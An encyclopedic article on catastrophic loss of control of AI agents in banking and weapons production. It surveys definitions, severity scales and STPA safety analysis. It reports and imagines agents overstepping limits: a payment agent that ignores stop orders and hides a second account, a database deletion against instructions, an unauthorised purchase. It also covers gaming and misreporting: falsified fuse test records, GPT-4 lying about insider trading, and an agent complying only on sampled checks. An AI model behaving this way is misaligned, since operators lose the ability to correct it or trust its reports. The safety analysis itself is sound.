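# Catastrophic loss of control of AI systems in finance, weapons production and other high-security sectors

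## The scenario and the terms needed to follow it

In AI safety, loss of control means that the people responsible for an AI system can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop it. This is most worrying where the system has real authority and a failure would have effects far beyond the organisation that runs it. Those conditions apply to banks, exchanges, arms makers and armed forces, all of which are giving AI systems some authority to act.

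Suppose a bank puts an AI system in charge of its short-term cash. The system reads account balances, forecasts what the bank will owe by evening, and sends payments up to a fixed value without human approval. One morning it starts sending payments that no instruction calls for, each just under the limit. Staff notice after an hour and order it to stop, but the payments continue. They cancel its password and find that the system is also using a second account, which it opened weeks earlier. By the time an engineer cuts the connection to the payment network, the money has moved through other banks, and some of those banks can no longer meet their obligations.

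In a weapons factory, the same problem could develop more slowly. An AI system that schedules the machines and adjusts their settings could alter the settings on a line that makes missile fuses, record the faulty fuses as sound, and reverse engineers' corrections. Several armies could have missiles with these fuses in storage before anyone traces the fault.

Both stories are invented and leave the cause open. It could be an attacker, a software fault or a goal that nobody intended. Similar scenarios have been published. One, by Kalra and Boudreaux, is retold in *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers at Apollo Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI models. In this scenario, an AI system locks human administrators out of critical infrastructure, and hospitals and ports slow almost to a halt. People eventually take the systems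 offline while the AI resists removal, and recovery takes a long time. According to the review, no real event up to then had matched the scale of the concrete scenarios it covered.

### Agents and the people responsible for them

An AI model by itself produces text, images or other data. An AI agent is a model connected to tools, so it can take a series of actions. If a clerk asks a chatbot to follow up on an unpaid invoice, the chatbot can draft a reminder, which the clerk reads and sends or throws away. An agent with the same task can look up the invoice, send the reminder and update the ledger.

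When an agent acts on its own, no clerk reads its output first, so that safeguard is lost. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment with an advisory panel from more than 30 countries and international organisations, notes that an agent's failure can do harm directly, with no opportunity for a person to intervene. It lists financial services among the settings where this may matter most.

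Three parties share responsibility for an agent. The developer, such as OpenAI or Google, builds the underlying model. The operator, in this case the bank or the arms maker, runs the system in its own business or mission. The user, who may be a treasury clerk or a production engineer, gives it daily tasks. One organisation can fill more than one of these roles, but in a bank or a weapons plant they will often be separate, and each party can intervene in different ways. The developer can retrain or withdraw the model, but may not know what the bank has connected it to. The bank knows the connections and can cut them, but may have little insight into why the model behaves as it does. The clerk can cancel a task and raise the alarm.

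### Affordances and permissions

What an agent can do depends on its surroundings as well as its abilities. An affordance is a resource or channel through which an AI system can affect the world. For example, a model needs an email connection to send the messages it writes. A permission is an authorisation to use an affordance. Stix and colleagues give the example of a system that can access a social media site and read posts there but is not authorised to publish any.

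In the bank, the link to the payment network is an affordance, and the authority to send payments up to a fixed value is a permission. In the plant, the affordance is a connection to the machine controllers, and the permission might cover changes to the schedule but not to the settings. An agent needs both before it can act. Some affordances also give an agent access to others. An agent that can create accounts and manage passwords may be able to expand its own permissions, which is why the imaginary bank had a second account to shut down.

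Two incidents show why it matters how an operator enforces a permission. OpenAI's web-browsing agent bought a product for a user who had asked it only to find the cheapest option, although OpenAI had trained it to ask for consent before any purchase. In another case, a coding agent wiped a company's live database after being explicitly told to change nothing. Stix and colleagues discuss both as minor failures, well short of what they count as loss of control, and control was easy to regain. But in both cases, the agent was trained or instructed not to do something that it still had the access to do. A payment limit written into an agent's instructions is weak in the same way because it depends on the agent's obedience, unlike a limit enforced by the payment network.

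### What makes a sector high-security

Bengio and colleagues single out three features of a deployment environment, meaning the use of an AI system together with its technical and institutional setting, that bear on the risk of losing control:

- criticality, or how important the systems and processes are with which the AI interacts (energy grids and financial systems are among their examples);
- access, or the resources and channels through which the AI can affect the world, which is what the word "affordance" covers;
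- permissions, or the AI's authorisations to take particular actions, such as running code, starting financial transactions or opening accounts.

They wrote the list with individual systems in mind, but it can also define a kind of sector. A high-security sector is one whose processes are so critical that a failure can cause national or international harm, so governments and firms restrict both access and permissions. Few people or programs can access a payment network or a munitions line, and fewer still may change anything there. An AI agent that does useful work there needs that access and those permissions, which makes it one of the few insiders.

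Official lists of critical sectors give some idea of the range, though they differ. The European Union's cybersecurity directive lists banking and financial market infrastructure as sectors of high criticality. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's list includes the defence industrial base and nuclear reactors.

The risk from an AI system depends on what it does as well as on its sector. Stix and colleagues compare a military system that only scans and transliterates archival documents with one used in targeting. Only the targeting system is in what they call a high-stakes context, where a malfunction would have severe effects and would be likely to spread because of complexity and short reaction times. Similarly, a bank's chatbot that explains mortgage terms can embarrass the bank and may mislead customers, but it has no access to the payment network.

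Secrecy helps protect these sectors. A plant's controls are harder to subvert if an attacker does not know how they are arranged. A closed network also keeps out many of the web pages and files in which an outsider could hide instructions for an agent. An arms maker would therefore be foolish to publish its control systems for the sake of transparency.

The same secrecy keeps out people who might find faults. Independent checking is limited even for ordinary commercial models. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a study for the research institute RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found that detecting loss of control depends on tests before release and monitoring by the developers themselves, with limited validation by third parties. They also warned that models may behave differently in tests than in use. Bengio and colleagues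 similarly point out that some faults appear only in real use. Outside testers cannot observe real use on a classified network or in a bank's internal systems, and outsiders may not hear of incidents there. A lack of publicly reported incidents is therefore weaker evidence of safety in these sectors than in online retail, for example, but it is not evidence of hidden disasters either.

### Who has raised the scenario

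The general fear of losing control of AI dates from the early days of computing, and Bengio and colleagues trace it to Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener. The version that concerns banks and armies is more recent. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Hendrycks and colleagues, divides the danger into malicious use, competitive races, organisational failings and rogue AI. The part most relevant to high-security sectors is its account of races, in which military or corporate rivalry could rush people into handing decisions to AI systems before anyone can control them reliably. The survey also includes short fictional accounts of automated warfare and an autonomous economy.

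*Catastrophic AI Scenarios* (Eisenpress, 2024), a guide for the Future of Life Institute, describes an early experiment that gives the financial version of the scenario some support. Researchers set up GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, as a stock trader in a simulated market. They gave it a tip and warned it that the tip was inside information and that trading on it would be illegal. The model complied at first, but under growing pressure to make a profit it traded on the tip, then denied to its simulated manager that it had done so. The experiment showed that a model could break a rule and hide the fact, but not how often a trading system inside a real firm, with other controls around it, would do the same.

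Governments began to commission work on the subject at about this time. *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024) is an action plan written for review by the US State Department, whose review did not amount to endorsement. VentureBeat reported that the writers' company, Gladstone AI, had consulted more than 200 people since October 2022, including executives at AI laboratories and national security officials. According to TIME, the plan set out two categories of risk, weaponisation and loss of control. Harris and colleagues used "loss of control" for an extreme case, in which a future system is so capable that it "escapes all human efforts to contain its impact". The imaginary bank scenario does not require such a capable system, since a system can do great damage merely by acting faster than its overseers.

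Later work turned towards preparation. In July 2025, Somani and colleagues called loss of control "increasingly plausible", citing early signs of deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication in advanced models. They found no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response. In November 2025, Stix and colleagues published their review of 130 works, which found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, only 12 of them concrete enough to estimate the economic damage. Two of the 12 were set in critical infrastructure and two involved military use of AI. Confident claims about how such an event would unfold therefore rest on very few worked-out cases, if any.

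*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a report from the US think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, compares AI with aircraft, nuclear plants and medical devices, where sophisticated systems have exceeded their operators' ability to intervene despite extensive testing. The institute had also run two tabletop exercises, which exposed a gap in understanding of what a loss of control would entail. The comparison with older technologies is a fair reason to take the problem seriously as engineering, but it doesn't show how often AI systems will fail in this way. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues concede in the report's web edition that hard evidence of AI's potential for loss of control does not yet exist. They do have evidence of separate warning signs, mostly from experiments and some from systems in use.

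The most prominent recent warning came from Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, at the Doha Forum in Qatar on 5 December 2026. She said that increasingly available and autonomous tools, added to an already tense world, could bring "unprecedented danger" (*Speech by Blaise Metreweli, Chief of SIS, 5 December 2026*, 2026). Most of the "potentially catastrophic risks" she listed concern people who misuse AI, for example to develop weapons or attack infrastructure. But she also called for mechanisms to keep AI capabilities from surging beyond human oversight and control (Newsday, *British spy chief warns of AI's 'catastrophic risks' and cyber disruption ahead*, 2026), and urged developers to open their laboratories to testing.

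Her agency works alongside the AI laboratories, which she said gives it a "privileged view" of the danger. That may well be true, but the public cannot inspect what MI6 has seen, so the speech is better evidence of official concern than of the risk itself. Intelligence chiefs also differ in emphasis. John Ratcliffe, director of the US Central Intelligence Agency, replied the same day by stressing AI's potential benefits for disease research and for food and water security, provided that people direct it properly, according to Gulf News' *Could AI escape human control?*.

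### What is in dispute

Everyone in this debate accepts that AI systems sometimes disobey instructions, but they disagree over whether disobedience could grow into a disaster that operators cannot stop. In a review of the literature, Bengio and colleagues found that some experts think catastrophic loss of control is implausible, because they believe AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Others consider even human extinction possible. Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that current agents could not operate on their own for long enough to bring about such scenarios. They also reported that the length of task an agent can manage had doubled about every seven months since 2019, so such judgements go out of date quickly.

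An AI agent deployed in a high-security sector may already have access that an outside system would have to steal, such as a bank's payment credentials. It could therefore do serious harm with more modest abilities. It would still have to withstand its operators' attempts to stop it, or finish the damage before they tried. The likelihood of catastrophe depends largely on whether an agent could realistically do either in a given bank or plant.

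Definitions of loss of control range from harm that operators can contain at a cost to permanent catastrophe. How bad the outcome could be affects how much weight a small probability should carry. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues argue that even a five per cent chance of the worst case should make the risk a national security priority. Their figure is a hypothetical, not an estimate, and the argument depends on how bad the worst case is. It would be weaker if the worst case were a run of bank failures, which would be terrible but which most countries have recovered from.

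The obvious way to prevent a loss of control is to withhold affordances and permissions that a task does not require. Stix and colleagues would refuse some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits. They accept that such limits make a system less useful. If a person must approve every payment, for example, the bank loses much of the speed for which it wanted the agent. Competition discourages operators from setting these limits, and Bengio and colleagues expect some operators to face pressure to skimp on safeguards that require money or time.

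## When a failure counts as loss of control

The imaginary bank's cash system did not stop when ordered to, but an engineer eventually cut its connection. Some definitions of loss of control include that episode, while others exclude it because the bank could regain control. The choice of definition matters because the term now appears in law and regulation. California's Senate Bill 53 includes loss of control among the critical safety incidents that AI developers should identify and report, and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats it as a systemic risk. In June 2026, Apollo Research also cited an Illinois bill, speeches in the US Senate and debates in the House of Lords.

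Müller and Snell (2026) complain that even people who write at length about loss of control do not first say what control is. Their working definition is based on the "setting and getting of goals". This suggests that the bank could lose control of its cash system if an attacker took over setting the system's goals, or if a software fault left the bank's goals in place but stopped the bank from achieving them.

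### The main definitions

The EU Code, as Stix and colleagues quote it, concerns humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It sets no minimum level of harm and no condition about whether control can be recovered. The word "or" is also ambiguous. Stix and colleagues assume that losing one of these abilities is enough, so a model that people cannot steer but can switch off would qualify. But "losing the ability to read or write" usually means losing both, and if the Code is read the same way, a model with a working off switch would fall outside the definition.

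The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* defined loss of control much more strictly, as general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". It was unclear whether a failure counted if recovery was possible but slow and expensive. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues settled this by requiring that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible". They also distinguished these scenarios from today's cases of AI systems behaving in ways nobody intended.

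In RAND's definition, by Somani and colleagues, loss of control occurs when human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. The scale of the possible harm is part of the definition, but recovery is not.

The broadest of the main definitions is in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. It would have the Department of Energy evaluate how likely loss-of-control scenarios are. The bill lists several kinds of behaviour, any of which would qualify:

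- acting against instructions or programming, or breaking established rules;
- changing operational rules or safety constraints without authorisation;
- operating beyond the intended scope, or pursuing goals that the designers or operators did not intend;
- subverting oversight or shutdown mechanisms;
- otherwise behaving unpredictably "so as to be harmful to humanity".

If that last phrase applies only to unpredictable behaviour, an agent that books the wrong train against instructions has produced a loss-of-control scenario. If it applies to the whole list, hardly any known incident qualifies. The semicolons in the bill favour the second reading, while the word "otherwise" gives some support to the first.

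Tkeshelashvili and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which an AI system departs so far from its authorised constraints that the human operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse unwanted outcomes, even if somebody else could.

Other industries already use "loss of control" to mean different things, which adds to the confusion. Stix and colleagues found that in US defence documents it can refer to an adversary gaining control of a nuclear or autonomous weapon, to compromised information, or to mishaps in air combat. In aviation it can mean an aircraft's departure from its flight path, and in cybersecurity it can mean unauthorised access to personal data. An air force and its AI supplier could therefore sign a contract that mentions loss of control while having different events in mind.

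### Five hard cases

The table applies each definition to five cases. The first two happened, and the other three are hypothetical. The answers are interpretations of the wording, and the drafters might disagree with some of them. The answers for the bill are based on the broad reading.

| Case | EU Code | Bengio and colleagues | Somani and colleagues | Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Tkeshelashvili and colleagues |
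|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent deletes a database against instructions | Yes, if read literally | No | Only if the harm could be catastrophic | Yes | Only if the operator cannot restore the data |
| An agent buys something without asking | Yes, if read literally | No | No | Yes | Only if the operator cannot undo the purchase |
| A system locks out its operator, but the developer can stop it | Depends on which humans count | No | Depends on the possible harm | Yes | Yes |
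| An operator could switch a system off but cannot do without it | Not while it obeys | No | Not while oversight works | Not while it obeys | Not while it obeys |
| An attacker directs the system | Depends on which humans count | Not while the attacker controls it | Unclear | Yes | Yes |

In the database case, a coding agent from the software company Replit wiped a company's live data. Stix and colleagues accept that the Code's wording could cover this, since nobody managed to direct the agent reliably. The same reading would cover a model that cheats to get a high score on a test. But they think the drafters meant something more serious, for two reasons. First, the Code classes loss of control as a systemic risk, which must have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. A single company's lost database does not meet that description. Second, no concrete scenario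 in the literature describes such a small loss. This is weaker evidence, because people who write scenarios about advanced AI have little reason to write about small failures.

The same deletion would be far more serious at an institution that records who owns a country's shares and bonds. Trading might stop for a day if the institution had a sound backup, but without one nobody could be sure who owned what. The agent would behave identically in both cases, so a definition based on behaviour alone, like the bill's, would classify them the same way, even though only the second would be a national emergency.

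In the purchase case, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, Operator, was asked only to find the cheapest option but also bought it, whereas the Replit agent broke an explicit prohibition. Overstepping a task, as Operator did, could be harder to notice on a trading desk. If an agent is asked only to find the best price for a bond but also buys it, the record looks like that of any other trade.

In a scenario published by Kalra and Boudreaux, an AI system that provides security for sectors from banking to healthcare locks out its administrators because it starts to treat human delays as a risk and shutdown attempts as threats. Stix and colleagues count this as loss of control under both the Code and the 2025 Safety Report because there was no clear path to regaining control, even though people eventually found one.

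If the developer could have withdrawn the model at any time, the system would have remained under the developer's control, but the hospitals and banks would still have lost control of it. How much the developer's power helps them depends on how quickly it takes effect. A bank has arguably kept control through its supplier if it can have the model withdrawn within a minute, but not if withdrawal takes a day and the damage takes an hour. On a classified military network, the developer may have no connection to the system and so no way to withdraw the model.

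Dependence on AI is harder to classify. Bengio and colleagues distinguish "active" loss of control from a "passive" kind, in which people lose control by relying too heavily on AI for decisions or other important functions, but they leave the passive kind out of their chapter on loss of control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026), a framework for responding to catastrophic incidents, includes it. The framework separates adversarial loss of control, in which an AI system works against its overseers, from accidental loss of control, which includes long dependence that leaves people without the skills, or the collective will, to switch systems off. The accidental category also includes groups of AI systems that interact too fast for human oversight, or compete for a resource such as financial liquidity until they exhaust it.

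Dependence alone seems too broad a test for loss of control, because a bank also depends on electricity without having lost control of it. The case for calling it loss of control is stronger when the system starts to misbehave. If a payment agent misroutes one payment in a thousand, and switching it off would halt all the others, the bank may decide to tolerate the errors even though it can still switch the agent off. "Extremely costly" in the 2026 definition could cover that situation, if the cost of switching off counts as a cost of regaining control.

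The Safety Report's definition requires a system to be outside "anyone's" control, so a system taken over by an attacker does not qualify until the attacker loses control too. That could happen, since Bengio and colleagues note that people might direct an AI system to undermine human control, out of malice or because they think less human control is desirable. But a bank or an army would have little reason to wait for that before treating the takeover as a loss of control. Defence usage, which covers an adversary's seizure of a weapon, fits these sectors better, as does any definition that refers to the people responsible for the system.

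### Apollo's three degrees

Stix and colleagues respond to these disagreements by sorting events into three degrees of severity. A deviation does some harm but is easy to contain. Bounded loss of control does great damage and is difficult to contain, though people can eventually do it, perhaps with heavy losses. Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, with human extinction as the main example. They reserve the term "loss of control" for the bounded and strict degrees, and class both the Replit and the Operator incidents as deviations. They argue that each degree calls for different legal obligations, because governments that treat them alike may overreact to minor failures and prepare too little for serious ones.

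Stix and colleagues derived the degrees from a review of 130 works, in which they looked for passages that narrated the events leading to an outcome or argued in detail for how an AI system could cause it. Most of the works never used the term "loss of control", so the reviewers kept a scenario if it fitted any of four definitions: the EU Code, the 2025 Safety Report, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, or the Singapore Consensus, an international statement of research priorities with wording close to the Safety Report's. Of the 40 scenarios that remained, they could put a cost on 12, and they classed eight of these as bounded and four as strict.

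They wanted to rank the 12 scenarios on two measures, severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, both by keeping the AI system from doing more damage and by halting any process it has already started. They used economic cost as a proxy for both measures.

For the line between deviation and bounded loss of control, they borrowed a figure from the US government's Strategic National Risk Assessment of 2011. Under that assessment, a cyberattack on data became a national-level event if it caused losses of $1 billion or more, which is about $1.4 billion after inflation. They then converted costs into a score from 0 to 100:

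score = 100 × log10(cost in dollars) / log10(5.5 × 10^14)

The score is the base-10 logarithm of the cost in dollars, divided by about 14.74 and multiplied by 100. A cost of $1 scores 0, and $550 trillion, close to their estimate for human extinction, scores 100. A cost of $1.4 billion scores 62, and $624 billion scores 80. Each extra point multiplies the cost by about 1.4, and ten points multiply it by about 30, so the 18 points between 62 and 80 represent a cost about 450 times as high.

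The formula gives these scores for the eight bounded scenarios:

| Scenario | Estimated cost | Score |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system hacks into financial systems, steals billions and bribes people to approve its work | $3 billion | 64 |
| An email assistant gradually makes people anxious and distrustful | $6.3 billion a year | 66 |
| AI grid controllers cause months of blackouts | $2.26 trillion | 84 |
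| Military AI systems draw China and the United States into conflict | $5.5 trillion | 86 |
| A security system locks out administrators across critical sectors | $13.3 trillion | 89 |
| An AI system helps terrorists to make and release biological weapons | $14.4 trillion | 89 |
| People shut down an automated economy on which they depend | $16.7 trillion | 90 |
| An AI system releases a biological weapon that kills a large share of humanity | $120 trillion | 96 |

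Some of these estimates are very rough. For the lock-out scenario, Stix and colleagues imagined that a hurricane had struck the whole United States. They put the damage at between $1.28 trillion, based on Hurricane Sandy, and $25.4 trillion, based on Hurricane Maria, which devastated Puerto Rico. That twentyfold range takes up only nine points on the 100-point scale, so the scores look more precise than they are. The estimate for the financial theft may be too low because it counts only the stolen money, and a theft on that scale might also cause a run on the banks concerned.

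The email assistant is the oddest entry. In that scenario, its makers never measure how it makes people feel, and years pass before anyone notices the pattern. Nobody tries and fails to shut it down. It passed the review because it met at least one of four definitions, some of them very broad, and it then scored higher than an AI system that robs banks and bribes people. Cost may be a fair measure of how bad an event is, but it is little help in judging whether anyone had lost control.

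The reviewers' graph has separate axes for severity and persistence but uses one estimate for both, so all 12 scenarios lie on a diagonal line. Stix and colleagues defend this by citing evidence that longer blackouts, recessions and banking crises cost more, and they consider the two measures roughly equivalent for these scenarios. That may be true, but other failures would not fit naturally on the diagonal. An agent in finance could do enormous damage within minutes and then obey the first order to stop, while a fault in a weapons plant could last for years and do little harm until a war began.

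The lower threshold is also questionable. The 2011 assessment set a threshold of $100 million for cyberattacks on physical infrastructure, and for floods, earthquakes and wildfires. Stix and colleagues chose the highest of its economic thresholds. If an AI system did $500 million of damage to a power station, they would call it a deviation, although a cyberattack that did the same damage would be a national-level event under the assessment.

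Deaths are hard to place on a scale of this kind. For extinction and the deadliest pandemic, Stix and colleagues used a published value of $50,000 per life. At that rate, 28,000 deaths are equivalent to $1.4 billion. A weapons failure that killed 20,000 people but damaged little property would therefore count as a deviation, which they surely did not intend. They suggest that later work could measure harm to health or wellbeing directly, which would suit the defence sector much better.

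All four strict scenarios, at the top of the scale, have the same estimated cost of $543.5 trillion, because each ends in extinction and the reviewers used the same calculation for all of them. They concede that extinction may be over-represented because its cost is unusually easy to calculate. The bounded category is very wide, including both a $3 billion theft and a pandemic that kills at least a quarter of humanity. Stix and colleagues expect further research to divide it. Until then, the degrees are more useful as vocabulary than as measurements, which is roughly how their summary presents them.

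Deviations still matter even though the definition excludes them. Stix and colleagues suggest that some may be early warnings of worse events, and that it may be hard to identify when people lose control, particularly before the harm appears. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues grade warnings from level 0, with no observed sign of trouble, to level 5, where correction no longer works and there is harm at scale. Isolated incidents in real use belong at level 2, and consistent patterns across several deployments at level 3. People can use this scale to spot a run of small failures that a cost threshold would miss. For example, a bank could notice that its agents keep exceeding their instructions, even if each case costs only a few thousand dollars.

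### What "catastrophic" adds

Loss of control describes a relationship between people and a system, whereas "catastrophic" describes the amount of harm. Some definitions combine the two, such as those from Somani and colleagues and from a statement that AI experts signed in Shanghai in 2025. The statement refers to systems outside anyone's control "posing catastrophic and existential risks". Combining the two can lead readers to assume that one implies the other.

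Gruetzemacher adopts the 2026 Safety Report's definition on the grounds that it limits the subject to catastrophic and existential risks. According to a footnote in the same framework, however, even a permanent loss of control will not always lead to catastrophe or extinction. For example, a program might copy itself between poorly secured computers and use a little of their processing power. If nobody could ever find all the copies, the loss of control would be permanent, but the harm might amount to slightly higher electricity bills.

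Catastrophe can also happen while people remain in full control. A commander could order an AI-directed strike on the wrong target, and the system could carry it out exactly. Or a trader could mistype an instruction, and an agent could sell a huge holding within minutes, then stop as soon as anyone told it to. Regaining control of the agent would be easy, so the 2026 definition would not apply, but other firms might already be selling in response. Stix and colleagues compare this kind of harm to dominoes that keep falling after the first push. Their measure of persistence includes how hard it is to stop the chain of harm as well as the AI system.

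"Catastrophic" has no agreed threshold either. A loss of $1.4 billion may count as a national event, but a US statute that Stix and colleagues quote defines global catastrophic risk as harm or setback to human civilisation "at the global scale". The collapse of a large bank could easily pass the national threshold without coming near the global one. The national threshold is more useful for finance and defence, because governments would have to respond long before civilisation was in danger.

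By that standard, the imaginary bank may well have suffered a catastrophic loss of control, even though its engineer eventually cut the connection. The people responsible had tried to stop the system and failed, and by the time they succeeded, other banks could no longer meet their obligations.

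## Misuse, error and misaligned goals as causes

The story of the imaginary bank does not explain why its cash system began to send payments that nobody had ordered. The cause would hardly matter to the banks that went unpaid, but it would matter a great deal to the staff trying to stop the payments, because it affects which colleagues can help them and which screens they can trust.

The causes fall into three groups. Misuse is harm that a person intends. Error is unintended harm caused by a fault in the software, its instructions, settings or supervision. In misalignment, a system pursues goals that its developers or operators did not intend. The table divides these groups into six causes, with the bank's payment agent as the example.

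| Cause | Group | What fails first | Who could still intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outside attacker takes over the agent | Misuse | The barrier between strangers' commands and the agent | Treasury staff, the security team and the developer, against an opponent who may adapt |
| An insider turns the agent to theft or sabotage | Misuse | The rule that nobody can change limits or recipients alone | A colleague with equal authority, unless the insider also controls the alarms |
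| The operator delegates too much | Error | A management decision, perhaps months before any bad payment | The managers who made it, or a clerk who can still make payments by hand |
| Somebody specifies the task badly | Error | The instruction | The person who wrote it, since the agent will follow a corrected version |
| The software malfunctions | Error | A component, such as an update that duplicates payments | An engineer, who can switch the agent off or restore the old version |
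| The agent is misaligned | Misalignment | The model's training | Bank staff, who can cut the connection, and the developer, who can retrain the model |

The leaders of a bank that operates an AI agent can also misuse it, for example to hide losses. Nobody inside the bank has the authority to overrule them, so a regulator, the payment network or the developer would have to intervene.

Excessive delegation is easy to miss because nothing goes wrong at first. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) describes organisations that relax their safety rules after a period without incidents, which may have been luck. It also describes managers who know they should take a system offline but will not, because the business depends on it.

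A bad specification and a misaligned goal can produce the same behavior. Suppose a bank's AI agent is instructed to keep idle cash as low as possible, and it pays out money that the bank needs by evening. If the agent stops after a clerk rewrites the instruction, the instruction was probably at fault. If it keeps emptying the account or disguises what it is doing, the fault is more likely in its training. The GPT-4 trader that denied its insider trading to a simulated manager is a case of misalignment, because it had already been told in its instructions that the trade was illegal.

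These causes can also combine. An attacker who hijacks an agent with a $1,000 limit can do little damage, but could ruin a bank if its managers had already removed the limit.

### The control loop and STPA

Safety engineers can analyse an AI system before anyone knows whether misuse, error or misaligned goals will cause it to fail. They describe supervision as a loop. A controller, either a person or a machine, takes an action that changes a controlled process, and feedback about the process guides the controller's next action. When a driver brakes, the driver is the controller, the car is the process and the speedometer provides the feedback. The controller also relies on a process model, its beliefs about the state of the process. If the speedometer is faulty, a driver with good brakes can misjudge the car's speed and take a bend too fast.

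The engineer Nancy Leveson built a theory of accidents on this loop. In her account, an accident happens when controls fail to keep a system within safe limits, which is possible even if every part works as designed. The accompanying method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), has four steps. For the bank's payment agent, with invented figures, they would go roughly as follows.

The first step is to name the losses and hazards. A loss is an outcome that the bank cannot accept, such as being unable to pay what it owes. A hazard is a state of the system that could lead to the loss. Here, the hazard is that money leaves the account faster than staff can check where it is going.

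The second step is to draw the control loop. The treasury officer on duty is the controller, and the controlled process is the agent and the account it draws on. The officer's main control action is to suspend the agent's payments, and the feedback is a screen showing how much money has gone out. The agent in turn controls the account, so the full drawing has one loop above another.

**Step 3: look for unsafe control actions.** Suppose the agent has a limit of $1 million per payment and starts to send 20 payments a minute of $900,000 each. The order to suspend can be unsafe in four ways:

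- It is missing: the officer notices strange recipients but leaves the agent running.
- It is wrong: the officer suspends a healthy agent in the late afternoon, and the bank fails to make payments due that evening.
- It is mistimed: the officer suspends the agent after an hour, when 1,200 payments worth $1.08 billion have gone.
- It lasts for the wrong time: the officer suspends the agent, sees the payments stop, and restarts it before anyone finds its second account.

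The late suspension of the agent has several possible explanations. The officer may have had the right figures but needed a director's signature. The screen may have updated only once an hour. The officer may have acted promptly, but with an order that cancelled the agent's password but left an open session running. Or the agent may have stopped at once while payments already in the queue continued.

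The analysts then write a rule to limit the hazard, for example that no more than $50 million an hour may leave without a person's approval. If the payment gateway enforces that rule, an hour's delay costs at most $50 million instead of $1.08 billion. The cap would work equally well against an attacker, a software fault or a misaligned goal, but it would not stop an insider who could raise it.

The cause of a failure matters more when the analysts consider the feedback the officer receives. A malfunctioning agent may send garbled figures, but an attacker or a misaligned agent might send false but reassuring ones. The officer therefore needs a screen that takes its figures from the payment network rather than the agent. In the imaginary fuse factory, the equivalent is a test bench whose results the scheduling agent cannot edit.

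### Two studies of AI loss of control

Barrett and colleagues used STPA to build a checklist of ways to lose control of an AI system. They listed how each part could fail in a simple loop where a person supervises a system that contains an AI model. The person may be too slow, or may overestimate or underestimate the model's capabilities. The model may behave well only during tests, or it might manipulate the authentication system so that it can treat the real supervisor as an impostor.

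One example applies the checklist to a fictional intelligence agency whose AI agent reads suspects' chat messages and flags bomb plots. The loss is a bomb exploding in a crowded area, and the hazard is a plot that nobody identifies. Staff check samples of flagged and unflagged messages and update the agent when it performs badly. In one scenario, the agent works out which messages staff will sample and follows its instructions only for those. In another, plotters change their coded language while an update awaits approval.

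In the most awkward scenario for supervisors, the agent stops relying on the agency's list of key terms because it has found patterns that reveal plots better. Staff notice that it has ignored some of the terms and force it to comply, which makes it more likely to miss a bomb. The scenario illustrates how people can keep control and still make things worse. But staff would have trouble telling this agent from one that ignored the list for a bad reason, so the scenario is a weak argument for letting agents overrule them.

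The study covers only systems already in use and leaves out malicious people and groups of interacting agents. It therefore helps little with two of the bank's six causes, the attacker and the insider. Barrett and colleagues did not compare their approach with other methods, and they say that nobody knows whether it would work for far more capable AI. Their approach can help a bank see how a misaligned agent might get past its supervisors, but not how to prevent the misalignment.

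Six months later, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied STPA and two related methods to a coding agent inside a generic AI company. They listed eight hazards, which would need little rewording for a bank or an arms plant:

- The agent has more permissions than its task requires.
- People put its output to use without an effective independent check.
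- Automated filters alone decide which monitoring data reaches a person.
- The safeguards do not match the model's actual abilities or autonomy.
- The agent gets a problem outside the range for which anyone has validated it.
- The agent works faster than its overseers can detect trouble and intervene.
- The agent influences the tests, monitoring tools or training data used to judge it.
- Other systems depend on the agent so much that nobody can safely shut it down or undo its work.

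The bank's agent had the problem of speed, and the fuse factory's agent influenced its own test records.

Carlucci and colleagues examined what happens if the company's safety team shuts an agent down too late. The team may see the danger but have to wait for a decision, or the alert may sit in a queue. According to public documents, about 30 minutes pass between the end of an agent's session and human review. The hypothetical payment agent could send $540 million in that time.

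The public record on AI companies' safety frameworks shows who may authorise the temporary use of a model before its full audit, but not who may pause or restrict a model once people lose confidence in it. The companies may well have decided this internally. A bank that buys such a model should still ask who has that authority, since it may one day need to contact that person.

Another method covers the gradual decline of safeguards. Staff grant one exception, then another, and remove an alarm that has never caught anything. The number of changes to review grows, but the number of reviewers doesn't. Each decision is reasonable, but together they weaken multiple safeguards at the same time. This analysis assumes that nobody, including the AI agent, is trying to evade the safeguards.

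Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents, without operational data from any company. They did not confirm that the hazards occur in practice, and they did not rank them because they had no figures for likelihood or severity. They acknowledge that other analysts might draw the loops differently. They used a language model to draft about 250 candidate scenarios, then checked and condensed them, so the final list may reflect gaps in the model's output as well as their own oversights.

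### The test incidents of July and August 2026

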